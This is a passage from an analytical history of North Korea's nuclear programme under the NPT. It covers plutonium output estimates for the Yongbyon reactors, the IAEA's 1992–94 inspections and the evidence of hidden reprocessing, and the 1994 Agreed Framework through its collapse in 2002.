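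plutonium = P × C × 365 × 0.0009

P is the thermal power in megawatts. C is the capacity factor, the heat the reactor produces in a year divided by what it would produce running at full power all year. Multiplying P, C and 365 days gives the year's heat in megawatt-days. The last number, 0.9 grams per megawatt-day, converts that heat into plutonium. It is close to one gram because a megawatt-day of heat requires splitting about a gram of uranium, and in a gas-graphite reactor nearly as many uranium-238 atoms turn into plutonium as uranium-235 atoms split.

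Albright thought 80 per cent was about the highest capacity factor the small reactor could reach. At that level:

25 × 0.8 × 365 = 7,300 megawatt-days

7,300 × 0.9 grams = 6,570 grams, or about 6.6 kilograms a year

That is a little less than the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms. At 60 per cent, close to the historical average for commercial gas-graphite reactors, the result is 4.9 kilograms.

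May and colleagues give a lower figure, half a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, as a rough average for reactors in general, and warn that the true figure varies with fuel and design. The yield also falls when fuel stays in the reactor for a long time, because some of the plutonium splits. For the Taechon reactor, Albright uses 0.9 grams if the operators want weapons-grade plutonium and about 0.6 if they run it for electricity. The table applies his figures to all three reactors.

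| Reactor | Heat (megawatts) | Plutonium a year at 60% capacity | At 80% capacity | Significant quantities a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MWe | 25 | 4.9 kg | 6.6 kg | 0.6–0.8 |
| 50 MWe | 200 | 39 kg | 53 kg | 5–7 |
| 200 MWe, run for weapons-grade plutonium | 700 | 138 kg | 184 kg | 17–23 |
| 200 MWe, run for electricity | 700 | 92 kg | 123 kg | 11–15 |

The larger reactors would have greatly increased North Korea's plutonium production. Albright calculated that the two at Yongbyon alone could have made about 625 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium by 2010, enough for some 125 weapons at 5 kilograms each. But neither of the larger reactors ever ran. Apart from a few grams from the research reactor, all the plutonium available for the 2006 test came from a reactor that North Korea began building about six years before it joined the treaty.

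The small reactor also performed worse than the formula allows. Its operators had trouble for at least the first year and a half. In 1994 they unloaded about 48 tonnes of fuel, and Albright's middle estimate is that each tonne had produced 600 megawatt-days of heat. That makes 28,800 megawatt-days and, at 0.9 grams of plutonium each, about 26 kilograms. (Albright gives 25, plus or minus 8.) A 25-megawatt reactor produces this much heat in 1,152 days at full power. If the fuel had been in place since 1986, as North Korea maintained, the reactor's capacity factor was about 40 per cent and it made a little over 3 kilograms of plutonium a year.

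### What membership brought

Four things might count as benefits of membership: technology, money from the IAEA, the promise of light-water reactors, and time.

There is very little evidence that North Korea obtained technology for Yongbyon through the treaty. The working reactor, its fuel plant and the hot cells existed or were nearly complete when it joined in 1985, and the designs for the later plants were public. Membership also should not have made nuclear equipment easier to buy before North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992. Article III forbids members to export specially designed nuclear equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the resulting material will be under safeguards, with no exception for members that have yet to conclude a safeguards agreement.

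The IAEA did give North Korea technical assistance, though its Board suspended all but the medical part in June 1994. Albright puts the amount at about $250,000 a year. Even if the agency had paid that much every year for the twenty years between North Korea's joining and the suspension, which is only a guess, the total would have been $5 million. May and colleagues estimate that dismantling the plants would cost at least a few hundred million dollars. Money is a poor measure of what a scientist learns at a conference or in a foreign laboratory, and Peh and Park repeat an allegation that North Korea joined the IAEA to learn about reactor design. But it joined in 1974, with the support of the European communist states and eleven years before it acceded to the NPT. If the allegation is true, it is a criticism of the IAEA's mandate to promote nuclear technology rather than of the treaty.

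The light-water reactors were a much larger prize. May and colleagues write that the Soviet Union persuaded North Korea to join the NPT by promising two of them, though other accounts give three or four. According to Hungarian archives, however, the two sides had practically reached a preliminary agreement on building, operating and financing a nuclear power station when Soviet planners visited Pyongyang in February 1985, ten months before accession. That agreement built on an earlier understanding of unknown date. Szalontai and Radchenko conclude that accession did not cause the Soviet change of mind. Relations had improved markedly in 1984, when Moscow was isolated and wanted friends, and it was also supplying North Korea with modern fighter aircraft.

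The Soviet Union still pressed North Korea to join the treaty. According to Szalontai and Radchenko, it feared international criticism if it gave reactors to a state outside the treaty, and it knew that it could not control Kim Il Sung by other means. The final agreement is usually dated 25 December 1985, thirteen days after North Korea joined. The two accounts can both be right if Moscow agreed in principle for political reasons and then held back the contract until North Korea joined. Moscow treated other countries inconsistently. It promised Cuba two reactors in 1976 even though Cuba refused to sign the NPT. Vietnam signed in 1982 and asked for a power station in 1983, but did not get one. When Hungary planned a research reactor for Algeria, the Soviet Union would not supply the fuel until Algeria signed.

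North Korea never received the promised reactors. It said it could not pay even for the site survey, and Russia withdrew the offer after the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991. The reactors would have needed Soviet fuel and made plutonium that is less convenient for weapons. North Korea gained at most the expectation of such reactors, which it raised again in the negotiations that led to the 1994 deal.

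The treaty could also have helped by giving North Korea time. American intelligence had found the small reactor in the early or mid-1980s, while it was under construction, and Western governments were worried enough to ask Moscow to intervene. Once North Korea had acceded, Albright writes, "International interest then faded, even after the reactor began operating". Interest revived in 1989, when the press reported a long, narrow building at Yongbyon that looked like a reprocessing plant. In the meantime North Korea had started its reactor and begun two more large plants. The treaty had reassured people before anyone had inspected the reactor.

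How much this quiet helped North Korea depends on what other governments would have done if it had not joined the treaty. Before it joined, they had responded to the reactor by asking it to join. They might have kept pressing, and a reprocessing plant begun in 1987 by a state outside the treaty might have alarmed them sooner. They might also have given it little attention anyway, with so much else happening between Washington and Moscow in those years.

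### Why safeguards took six years

North Korea's safeguards agreement was due in June 1987, but the country did not sign it until 30 January 1992, and it took effect that April. The NPT set a deadline but no penalty for missing it. As Peh and Park point out, the treaty also has no secretariat or executive board of its own, so no treaty body was responsible for following up with late members.

North Korea's stated reason was the American nuclear weapons in South Korea, and it wanted any inspection of its own plants to be matched by inspection of American bases in the South. Peh and Park quote the historian Sergey Radchenko's view that North Korea aimed to sell compliance "at as high a price as possible". On this account, Kim Il Sung wanted direct talks with the United States and progress on his proposals for Korea, and compliance was the only part of the problem he personally controlled.

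The events of 1991 fit this explanation fairly well. The American and Soviet presidents said they would withdraw tactical nuclear weapons from other countries. In December the South Korean president, Roh Tae-woo, declared that none remained in his country, and the two Koreas then agreed on a joint declaration against nuclear weapons. North Korea signed its safeguards agreement within weeks. But Georgii Kunadze, a Russian deputy foreign minister, had also threatened to end cooperation on the power station, arms sales and supplies of oil and nuclear fuel. North Korea said it would sign only "if the international pressure ceases", although the pressure seems to have been part of why it signed.

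Concealment would also explain the delay. By North Korea's own account, it first separated plutonium in the Radiochemical Laboratory in 1990, nearly three years after the deadline. American officials believed North Korea had camouflaged two waste sites shortly before inspectors arrived. Kim Il Sung may well have put off the inspectors both to bargain for concessions and to hide plutonium.

During the delay, from June 1987 to April 1992, the reactor made about 15 kilograms of plutonium, nearly two significant quantities. This estimate assumes a constant rate of a little over 3 kilograms a year, although the reactor ran better in the later years. Most of that plutonium may have stayed inside the fuel, and inspectors could not have forbidden North Korea to make it or separate it. If the agreement had come into force on time, though, they would have been measuring the fuel from the reactor's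 second year. They would have been at Yongbyon in 1989, when the reactor stood idle for about 70 days and its operators could have removed fuel unseen. They could also have checked the design of the reprocessing plant during its construction and watched the first plutonium come out.

The Soviet Union had one strong source of leverage in 1985, the power station that Kim Il Sung wanted, and used it only to get him to join the treaty. If it had withheld the contract until a safeguards agreement was in force, North Korea would have had a reason to conclude the agreement on time. Kunadze's threat shows that Moscow eventually understood this, but by then the Soviet Union, which had promised the power station, was collapsing.

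### If North Korea had never joined

If North Korea had stayed outside the treaty, as India and Pakistan did, the research reactor would have remained under the 1977 agreement, and the small gas-graphite reactor would still have started in 1986 with North Korean fuel. Running that reactor without inspectors would not have violated any treaty. The missing safeguards of 1987 to 1992 therefore gave North Korea an advantage over members that kept their promises, but not over non-members.

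The treaty's role in the Radiochemical Laboratory is less certain. North Korea knew the chemistry and had a public design to follow. It bought tanks, glass and chemicals abroad, and Japanese or European firms might have been more careful about selling to a country outside the treaty. Yet Pakistan stayed outside the treaty and still developed the capability to make weapons, even though exporters had good reason to watch it. More careful exporters might have delayed North Korea by some months or even a few years, but they probably would not have stopped a government that was prepared to build most of the plant itself.

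An outside power could perhaps have stopped the programme by other means. South Korea started work towards a nuclear weapon in 1969 but gave it up under American pressure, because it valued American protection more. North Korea had no patron with that much influence over it. Szalontai and Radchenko think that Soviet political control had drastically declined since 1960, and China was always available as an alternative. The Soviet Union denied North Korea power stations for almost twenty years, during which North Korea learned to build reactors without Soviet help.

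If North Korea had stayed outside the treaty, it would probably have had the same reactor on the same date and a reprocessing plant at about the same time or somewhat later. The treaty seems to have helped mainly by making other governments worry less than they should have for three or four years after 1985. Even that had more to do with the missing safeguards agreement than with the right to peaceful use, because governments were reassured by a promise of inspection that North Korea had not yet kept. This judgement rests on accounts from Western officials and inspectors and on the archives of North Korea's former allies. North Korean records might show that membership brought foreign help that outsiders did not notice.

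Other governments would have found it harder to examine North Korea if it had been outside the treaty. In May 1992, as a member, it had to give the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, and Blix's delegation walked through the reprocessing plant and all three gas-graphite reactors. It also had to let inspectors take samples, which satellites could not do.

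## What the inspectors found and what they could not establish

North Korea sent the IAEA its initial report on 4 May 1992, and Hans Blix led a delegation to Yongbyon a week later. Officials there told him that the Radiochemical Laboratory had processed some damaged fuel rods from the 5 MWe reactor in the spring of 1990, separating about 100 grams of plutonium in a single run. According to Albright, the declared rods held about 130 grams, of which the operators recovered about 90 and lost the rest in waste and equipment. He calculates that this much plutonium would come from about 70 rods, and the reactor could hold some 8,000. A loss of 30 per cent is high but believable in a new plant.

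A hundred grams of plutonium is far too little for a bomb, so the inspectors had to find out whether North Korea had separated more. The IAEA carried out six inspections up to February 1993, and at first North Korea cooperated. It invited IAEA officials to visit any site, including sites not in its report. When inspectors asked for samples of the most radioactive waste, the plant's technicians had no proper way to reach it and improvised. North Korean officials later told the agency that some of the technicians had received excessive doses of radiation.

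This openness is surprising in a government with something to hide, but North Korea may not have known how much the samples would reveal. The IAEA's method, developed for Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, could detect a few femtograms of plutonium (a femtogram is a millionth of a billionth of a gram). Laboratories in Austria, elsewhere in Europe and in the United States analysed the samples, and the first inconsistencies appeared in July 1992.

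### Dating the plutonium

Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, less than half a per cent in this case, which decays into americium-241. Because americium is a different element, the chemical process that purifies plutonium also removes it. Fresh americium then builds up at a known rate, so its amount shows how long ago the plutonium was purified.

Suppose a sample contains y grams of plutonium-241 and x grams of americium-241. All the americium began as plutonium-241, and the atoms of the two isotopes have practically the same mass, so the sample originally held x + y grams of plutonium-241. Albright gives the equation for its decay:

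y = (x + y) × e^(−λt)

Solving it for t, the years since separation, gives:

t = −(1/λ) × ln(y / (x + y))

The constant λ is 0.053 per year, which corresponds to a half-life of about 13 years. Physicists now put the half-life at a little over 14 years, which would change the ages here by about three months at most. By this formula, about 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 turns into americium in one year, 10 per cent in two and 15 per cent in three. In plutonium from the declared campaign, close to 10 per cent should have turned into americium by the summer of 1992.

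The inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers turned liquid plutonium into an oxide. The IAEA's measurements of these samples were consistent with plutonium having been separated in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

Albright concedes that this evidence is open to dispute. The operators had cleaned the glove boxes with solvents, which might have removed more of one element than the other, distorting the ages. The IAEA therefore took samples from nearby places where nobody had used solvents, and found the same kind of inconsistency. Mixing could also cause errors, because a swipe containing traces of two batches would give a false date between the two real ones. But mixing could not make a single campaign in 1990 look like additional campaigns both before and after it.

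### The mismatch between plutonium and waste

The second test used plutonium-240, an isotope that forms when plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron without splitting. Its share of the plutonium rises the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. Reprocessing separates plutonium from other elements but does not separate its isotopes, so it cannot change that share. If the declared plutonium and the declared waste came from the same rods, the plutonium in both should have had the same share of plutonium-240.

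The share of plutonium-240 in the waste samples and glove boxes differed from the share in the plutonium that North Korea presented. In an informal briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that do not match and said there should be two more. By this reasoning, North Korea should also have had waste that matched the declared plutonium and plutonium that matched the declared waste.

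The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed. Each tonne would then have contained more plutonium, which again implied a larger total.

North Korea answered each point. It said that waste from its 1975 experiment with research-reactor fuel had mixed with the newer waste. It also said that the arrangement of the control rods had reduced the reaction on one side of the core, so the fuel was irradiated less evenly than the IAEA assumed. Some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations could account for a few of the discrepancies, but not the measurements in the glove boxes.

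The 1975 experiment is a particularly weak explanation for what inspectors found in the glove boxes, because it took place in another laboratory about twelve years before work began on the plant that housed them. It also could not explain the 1991 date. By 1992 about 60 per cent of the plutonium-241 from 1975 would have become americium, so any trace of it would have made a sample look older than it was. The control-rod account was more plausible, and operating records could have supported it, but North Korea produced few.

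### Grams or kilograms

The inspectors considered two explanations. North Korea might have reprocessed more fuel from its research reactor than it admitted, which would have yielded a few tens of grams at most. Or it might have taken more rods from the 5 MWe reactor, which could have yielded several kilograms. Blix told the Council that the analysis could not distinguish grams from kilograms. Both tests measured proportions, which are the same whether a smear comes from a large batch or a small one.

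Outsiders estimated the kilograms of plutonium another way, starting from how long the reactor had been shut down. In December 1993 the American defence secretary, Les Aspin, said on television that the reactor had stood idle for 100 days in 1989, long enough for North Korea to remove fuel for a bomb or perhaps a bomb and a half. An American official later told Albright that the true figure was nearer 70 days. Albright used the refuelling rate of similar British reactors to estimate that the operators could have changed roughly half the core in that time with one unloading machine, and perhaps all of it with two. He estimated the plutonium in each tonne of fuel from the isotopes in the IAEA's samples.

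| Step | Half the core | Whole core |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel removed in 1989 | 25 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
| Plutonium per tonne | 0.27–0.30 kg | 0.27–0.30 kg |
| Plutonium in the fuel | about 7 kg | about 14 kg |
| Plutonium separated, if 10 per cent is lost | about 6 kg | about 13 kg |

Albright thought this might be enough for one weapon, perhaps two. But the calculation assumes that North Korea changed the fuel during the shutdown, and nobody outside the country knew whether it had. Albright called 6 to 13 kilograms a credible upper estimate and the declared 100 grams the lower one. He also warned that published estimates might be too high, because no analyst wanted to be caught underestimating.

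In its reports to its Board and to the Security Council, the IAEA did not commit to a figure for North Korea's plutonium. Peh and Park write that IAEA officials estimated 7 to 14 kilograms of separated plutonium, but the passage they cite gives Albright's own estimate of the plutonium in the fuel before any separation.

### The two waste sites

The volume of nuclear waste could show how much plutonium North Korea had separated. Blix told the Council that a few kilograms of plutonium are no larger than a fist, but that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, the declared plutonium would have produced about 20 cubic metres of waste, while 6 to 13 kilograms would have produced 1,200 to 2,600 cubic metres, or up to roughly the volume of an Olympic swimming pool.

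American satellite pictures from several years showed two places at Yongbyon where North Korea might have put such waste. One was an outdoor site with a pattern of round and square holes in concrete, typical of the waste stores that accompanied Soviet research reactors. The IAEA knew of a similar one at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Later pictures showed the Yongbyon site covered with earth, trees and shrubs, and the road to it gone. Across the road was North Korea's declared waste store, which was new and almost unused.

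The other was a building 50 metres long, about 150 metres east of the Radiochemical Laboratory. Early pictures showed two storeys, and trenches that might have held pipes running to the laboratory. Someone later banked earth against the lower storey, so the building seemed to have only one. IAEA officials visited it on 14 September 1992, before they had seen the pictures. They found a one-storey building with military equipment inside and had no instruments that could have revealed a basement.

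American officials said the camouflage was done shortly before inspections began, but according to Blix, pictures from the autumn of 1992 showed workers covering the outdoor site. If Blix was right, part of the concealment took place after IAEA teams had been working at Yongbyon for several months.

One of North Korea's grounds for refusing access was that the pictures came from a hostile government. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, nevertheless regards their use as a valuable precedent for the agency's access to national intelligence. The inspectors knew from the pictures where to look, but they could not see what lay underground, and the agency never took the samples that would have shown it.

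### The special inspection and the Security Council

Blix first tried to avoid a confrontation. In Vienna at the end of November 1992, he asked to visit both sites under North Korea's standing invitation. The atomic energy minister, Choi Hak Gun, did not refuse, but replied that taking samples on such a visit would not be "normal". After weeks of fruitless messages, a mission to Pyongyang in January and nearly two weeks of talks with the sixth inspection team, Blix formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993, the first the agency had ever requested at an undeclared site.

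North Korea's safeguards agreement allowed the IAEA to make a special inspection if the country's information was not enough for the agency to do its work. The agency needed North Korea's consent to enter an undeclared place, but if its Board declared an action "essential and urgent", it could call on the country to act without delay, even during a dispute. The Board looked at the satellite pictures in closed session and used those words in a resolution adopted without a vote on 25 February. The resolution gave Blix a month to report back, though Fischer mistakenly gives the deadline as three months. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT on 12 March, but Blix pointed out that the safeguards agreement remained in force during the notice period.

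On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance. Blix had reported that North Korea was denying access to the two sites and for ordinary inspections, and the breaches he listed concerned access and cooperation. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons, but it did not find that any had.

The case went to the Security Council, which adopted Resolution 825 on 11 May by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The Council called on North Korea to comply with its safeguards agreement as the Board had specified in February. It asked Blix to keep consulting and urged other governments to encourage a favourable response. At China's insistence, the resolution threatened no sanctions.

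North Korea called the resolution interference in its internal affairs. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993), little changed over the following months. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June but still told the agency that the inspectors due in August could only change the tapes and batteries of their surveillance equipment. When an IAEA team came to Pyongyang in September to discuss access, North Korean officials demanded that the agency apologise, cancel its resolutions and hold the responsible staff to account.

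The IAEA's findings had led the Council to act, as Peh and Park emphasise, but North Korea faced no penalty for refusing to open the waste sites, and they stayed closed.

### The unloading of the reactor

Examining the reactor's fuel was another way to estimate the hidden plutonium. North Korea said that all the fuel except the damaged rods had been in place since the reactor started in 1986. If so, it could not have obtained kilograms of plutonium from the reactor. But if the operators had replaced much of the core in 1989, some of the fuel would have been inside for only about five years.

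Inspectors could not tell which of these accounts was true from the total amount of plutonium in the core. The reactor could plausibly have made Albright's 25 kilograms by running at about 40 per cent of capacity since 1986 or a little over 60 per cent since 1989. Inspectors therefore had to measure individual rods and know where each had been in the core, because fuel in the centre receives several times as much irradiation as fuel near the edge. A rod placed in the centre in 1989 could resemble one that had spent eight years further out. The IAEA wanted to set aside a few hundred of the roughly 7,700 rods, from chosen positions, and measure them later.

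The IAEA had explained this to North Korea in February 1993. On 19 April 1994 North Korea announced that it would soon refuel the reactor, and on 12 May it told the agency the work had begun. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) calls the unsupervised unloading a serious violation of the safeguards agreement. North Korea let inspectors watch the rest of the unloading but would not let them select rods. It proposed that they take samples later from the cooling pond, where they would have had no reliable way to tell which part of the core a rod came from.

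North Korea had said unloading would take two months. By 27 May it had removed almost half the fuel, working around the clock with a second machine that had arrived a few weeks earlier. On 30 May the president of the Security Council urged it to proceed in a way that would still allow the measurements. The agency proposed three ways to do this and concluded that there was no technical or safety reason to reject any of them. On 2 June Blix informed the Council that the chance to select the rods was gone. He wrote that the agency could no longer give assurance that nobody had diverted nuclear material, which was the overall aim of safeguards in North Korea. (Peh and Park date this letter to the summer of 1993, a year too early.) Once the rods were mixed in the pond, nobody could reconstruct their positions.

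A government with nothing to hide could have cleared itself of the most serious suspicion by letting inspectors choose a few hundred rods. But North Korea's hurry does not prove that it had changed the core in 1989, because it might have wanted to keep others uncertain whatever the rods would have shown. It was a weak state bargaining with the United States, and as long as nobody could rule out a bomb, others had a reason to negotiate and to be careful about using force.

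### A late warning

The inspectors had the first evidence that the declaration was false within about two months of receiving it. If North Korea had kept up the cooperation it offered at the start, they might well have learned how much plutonium was missing. Fischer counts the laboratory work among the agency's successes, along with the Board's reaffirmation of its right to special inspections. He adds that North Korea had successfully resisted every such inspection and that the procedure had proved "very confrontational".

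The first campaign, however, took place in 1989, about three years before the inspectors found the first inconsistency, and the last ended before the safeguards agreement took effect. North Korea had probably separated all the disputed plutonium before the inspectors arrived. Even prompt access to the waste sites would only have shown governments how much plutonium to look for. Governments had to choose a response in 1993 and 1994 without knowing how much was missing. A few tens of grams would have left North Korea far from a bomb and given governments time to negotiate, while 10 kilograms might already have been enough for its first weapon.

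The inspectors could establish more about plutonium that was still in the fuel. They had seals and cameras at Yongbyon, though some cameras stopped and some seals broke between February 1993 and March 1994. Samples and radiation measurements later taken from the reprocessing plant showed no sign that it had handled recently irradiated fuel in that period. The inspectors were also reasonably confident that nobody had diverted the fuel unloaded in 1994. In March of that year, however, they were surprised to find a nearly complete second processing line that would have roughly doubled the plant's capacity.

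The IAEA never managed to verify North Korea's initial report. Blix (1996) told the Security Council that talks had made no progress even on preserving the information needed for verification. In September 2000 the agency estimated that verification would take three to four years with full North Korean cooperation. North Korea had still not agreed to discuss this work when it ordered the inspectors out in December 2002.

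## Whether the 1994 Agreed Framework prevented a weapon or preserved the option

In June 1994 the fuel North Korea had unloaded from its reactor was in a cooling pond at Yongbyon, in the same complex as a plant that could extract the fuel's plutonium. The Clinton administration had reportedly spent the spring planning an air attack on the complex (Pollack 2003, *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework*). Senior officials assumed the attack would start a full-scale war in Korea, and opinions still differ on whether Clinton would have ordered it. In June former president Jimmy Carter travelled to Pyongyang, where Kim Il Sung offered to freeze the nuclear programme in exchange for talks. On 21 October the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, and North Korea's first vice foreign minister, Kang Sok Ju, signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva.

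Defenders of the Agreed Framework say it kept North Korea from making plutonium for eight years. Critics say the United States paid North Korea to keep everything it would need to make bombs later. Both claims can be true, and weighing them requires looking at what each side had to do and when.

### The terms

Neither government trusted the other to go first, so the negotiators divided the exchange into matched steps. The table follows the text in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994) and uses Pollack's account for when the used fuel would leave.

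| Stage | North Korea's part | The American part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First one to three months | Freeze the reactors, reprocessing plant and fuel factory, with IAEA monitoring | Begin oil deliveries, rising to 500,000 tons a year; reduce trade barriers | Freeze on time, oil often late, sanctions eased slowly |
| Signature of a contract for two light-water reactors | Readmit ordinary inspections at sites outside the freeze | Try to secure the contract within six months | Contract signed in December 1995, eight months late |
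| "Significant portion" of the new reactors complete, key nuclear parts not yet delivered | Comply fully with safeguards and let the IAEA verify the 1992 report | Bring the project to this point | Not reached |
| Arrival of the nuclear parts | Let the used fuel leave the country | Deliver the parts | Not reached |
| Completion of the new reactors | Finish dismantling the old plants | Provide about 2,000 megawatts of capacity, with a target date of 2003 | Not reached |

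North Korea also promised to stay in the NPT and to "consistently take steps" to carry out the 1992 declaration in which the two Koreas renounced reprocessing and enrichment. The United States promised formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and both sides promised to move towards normal relations. In a separate *Letter of Assurances*, Clinton (1994) pledged "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the oil. If the reactor project failed through no fault of North Korea, he would provide one from the United States, subject to congressional approval.

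The Security Council welcomed the freeze in November 1994 and, according to the IAEA's summary, called it a voluntary measure beyond what the treaty and the safeguards agreement required. This is good evidence for the loophole argument, because the United States had to offer something in return for a halt that the treaty did not require. The Council might have demanded a halt from North Korea, which was in non-compliance, but the year before it had not agreed even to threaten sanctions.

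### What stayed at Yongbyon

The freeze shut down the plants but did not dismantle them. North Korea kept its reactor, its reprocessing plant with a nearly complete second line, and the engineers who had run them. It also kept about 8,000 used fuel rods, which Albright estimated held 25 kilograms of plutonium, plus or minus 8. That would be enough for three to six weapons at 5 kilograms each. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) gives 25 to 30 kilograms, enough for five or six.

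In April 1996 an American contractor began sealing the rods in stainless steel cans. By the end of 1997 it had finished more than 95 per cent of the work, according to the Arms Control Association. The cans kept the fuel from corroding, which removed North Korea's best civilian argument for reprocessing, but they also preserved the plutonium in it. The plan was to ship the cans abroad, though NTI's *US-DPRK Agreed Framework* notes that nobody had identified a destination when the work began. North Korea did not let the IAEA measure the plutonium in the rods, so the 25 kilograms remained an estimate.

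The freeze also did not cover research on the bomb itself, although the NPT still forbade North Korea to build one. NTI cites a Russian foreign ministry report that North Korea carried out more than 70 tests of explosive triggers near Yongbyon between 1991 and 1994. The Agreed Framework did not provide for inspections of such work.

### How each side performed

North Korea froze the plants promptly. The IAEA kept inspectors there continuously and monitored the site around the clock with 15 cameras. In early 2002, US Secretary of State Colin Powell still acknowledged that North Korea was keeping its commitments under the deal.

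North Korea was much less cooperative about its past nuclear activities. In 1998 American government auditors reported that it had not let the IAEA install monitoring devices in nuclear waste tanks, and warned that it might have removed waste to hide an earlier diversion of plutonium. In 1999 the IAEA reported that essential parts of the unfinished 50 MWe reactor had been missing since inspectors first arrived in 1994. North Korea also blocked American proposals for a liaison office in Pyongyang, a step towards the normal relations it had asked for.

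One serious accusation turned out to be wrong. In 1998 American intelligence concluded that thousands of workers were building an underground reactor or reprocessing plant at Kumchang-ri, about 25 kilometres from Yongbyon. An American team visited in May 1999, after long negotiations over access in which the United States agreed to provide food aid. It found no such plant and judged the site unsuitable for reprocessing.

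Republicans won control of Congress weeks after the signing, and many of them disliked the deal. South Korea and Japan provided most of the money for the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), the consortium that was to build the reactors and supply the oil. KEDO often ran short of money. The oil for 1996–97 arrived about two months late, partly because North Korea had poor facilities for unloading it. After North Korea fired a long-range missile over Japan in August 1998, Congress removed the funding for oil, though the administration soon reaffirmed its commitment to the shipments. The United States lifted some sanctions in 1995 and more in 1999 and 2000.

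The reactors fell furthest behind. KEDO celebrated the pouring of the first concrete in August 2002, when the target date for completion was only a year away. The causes of the delay included a shortage of money and bad relations between the two Koreas. North Korea complained loudly and demanded compensation for the lost electricity, but Pollack points out that the delay also postponed when North Korea would have to account for its past plutonium production.

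The American assurance on nuclear weapons was also in doubt. In 2000 the two governments declared that neither had hostile intent towards the other, but in March 2002 the press reported that the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review listed North Korea as a possible target. In *Compliance Assessment of North Korean and U.S. Obligations Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Makhijani, Deller and Burroughs (2003) judge that the listing violated the Agreed Framework, and find that North Korea violated both the agreement and the NPT.

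### The enrichment evidence

By the late 1990s American officials had scattered reports of North Korean interest in centrifuges. In the summer of 2002 the intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea had a secret enrichment programme and had bought large quantities of materials for it in 2001. In November the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade.

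Some arithmetic shows how large a plant this implied. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. The physicist Richard Garwin, whom Pollack cites, calculated that a simple uranium bomb needs about 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and that 1,300 good centrifuges, each providing 3 units a year, would take three years to make it:

1,300 × 3 × 3 = 11,700 units, or about 195 units per kilogram

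A more efficient design needs less than half as much uranium. If each bomb took 25 kilograms, two bombs a year would require 50 kilograms and about 9,750 separative work units. North Korea would have needed some 3,250 of Garwin's centrifuges, or nearly 10,000 if each machine provided only one unit a year, as one report at the time stated.

Officials disagreed about how close North Korea was to such a plant. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Beyond the Agreed Framework* reports that some in the Bush administration expected production to begin between January 2004 and January 2006, at up to 100 kilograms a year, enough by their count for six bombs. That output would take twice as many centrifuges as the calculation above. By contrast, the political scientist Leon Sigal writes that the centrifuges North Korea began acquiring from Pakistan in 1998 were barely enough for a pilot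 programme. He links the larger purchases of 2001 to the Bush administration's refusal to hold talks and its disclosure that North Korea was a nuclear target. The refusal could have played a part, but the press reported the targeting only in March 2002, after the purchases.

The purpose of the enrichment programme is also disputed. American officials concluded that it was for weapons. Pollack considers it plausible that North Korea wanted to make its own fuel for the light-water reactors, since KEDO had promised only the first load and help finding a supplier for the rest. That would explain an interest in enrichment, but not why North Korea hid the programme while the reactors were still years from needing fuel.

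North Korea did later enrich uranium on a large scale. Hecker and Serbin (2021), in *North Korea Hinge Points*, estimate that it had roughly 650 to 900 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in December 2020, though they call the figure highly uncertain. This makes it hard to believe that the Americans invented the programme. But it is weak evidence of how many centrifuges were running in October 2002, because North Korea had eighteen more years, mostly without inspectors, to build more. Pollack thought North Korea had no working enrichment plant in 2002.

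North Korea seems to have broken the Agreed Framework by secretly building an enrichment plant, because it had agreed to take steps to implement a declaration against such plants. However, the Framework itself never mentions enrichment, and the NPT allows it under safeguards.

### October to December 2002

The Bush administration did not immediately raise the new intelligence with North Korea. When Powell met the North Korean foreign minister at the end of July, he already knew of the intelligence but still wanted to improve relations. In late August, Japan told the United States that Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi would soon visit Pyongyang. Pollack thinks this prompted Washington to act, because Japan might become a major aid donor to North Korea.

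James Kelly, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, visited Pyongyang from 3 to 5 October. He said that North Korea must dismantle the enrichment programme before relations could improve, but presented no detailed evidence. His hosts first called the charge a fabrication. After senior North Korean officials met through the night, Kang Sok Ju gave a defiant reply, which the Americans, after some debate, took as an admission. According to North Korea, Kang said only that his country was "entitled" to nuclear weapons.

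The United States announced the admission in mid-October. The IAEA wrote to North Korea on 17 and 18 October asking whether the report was true, and received no direct answer. On 25 October North Korea's foreign ministry offered to address American concerns in return for recognition of its sovereignty, a non-aggression treaty and no interference with its economic development. The Bush administration, which was preparing for war with Iraq, refused to negotiate because it did not want to reward a violation.

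On 14 November 2002, KEDO's board (the United States, South Korea, Japan and the European Union) suspended oil deliveries from December. KEDO (2002) made any resumption depend on "concrete and credible actions" to dismantle the enrichment programme completely. The board let a tanker already on its way with 47,000 tons of oil complete its delivery, according to the *Los Angeles Times*'s *Allies Agree With U.S., Suspend Oil for N. Korea* (2002). A week later North Korea declared that the Agreed Framework had collapsed and that the oil was the only part the Americans had ever carried out. On 29 November the IAEA's Board passed a resolution demanding an explanation of the enrichment reports, which North Korea rejected.

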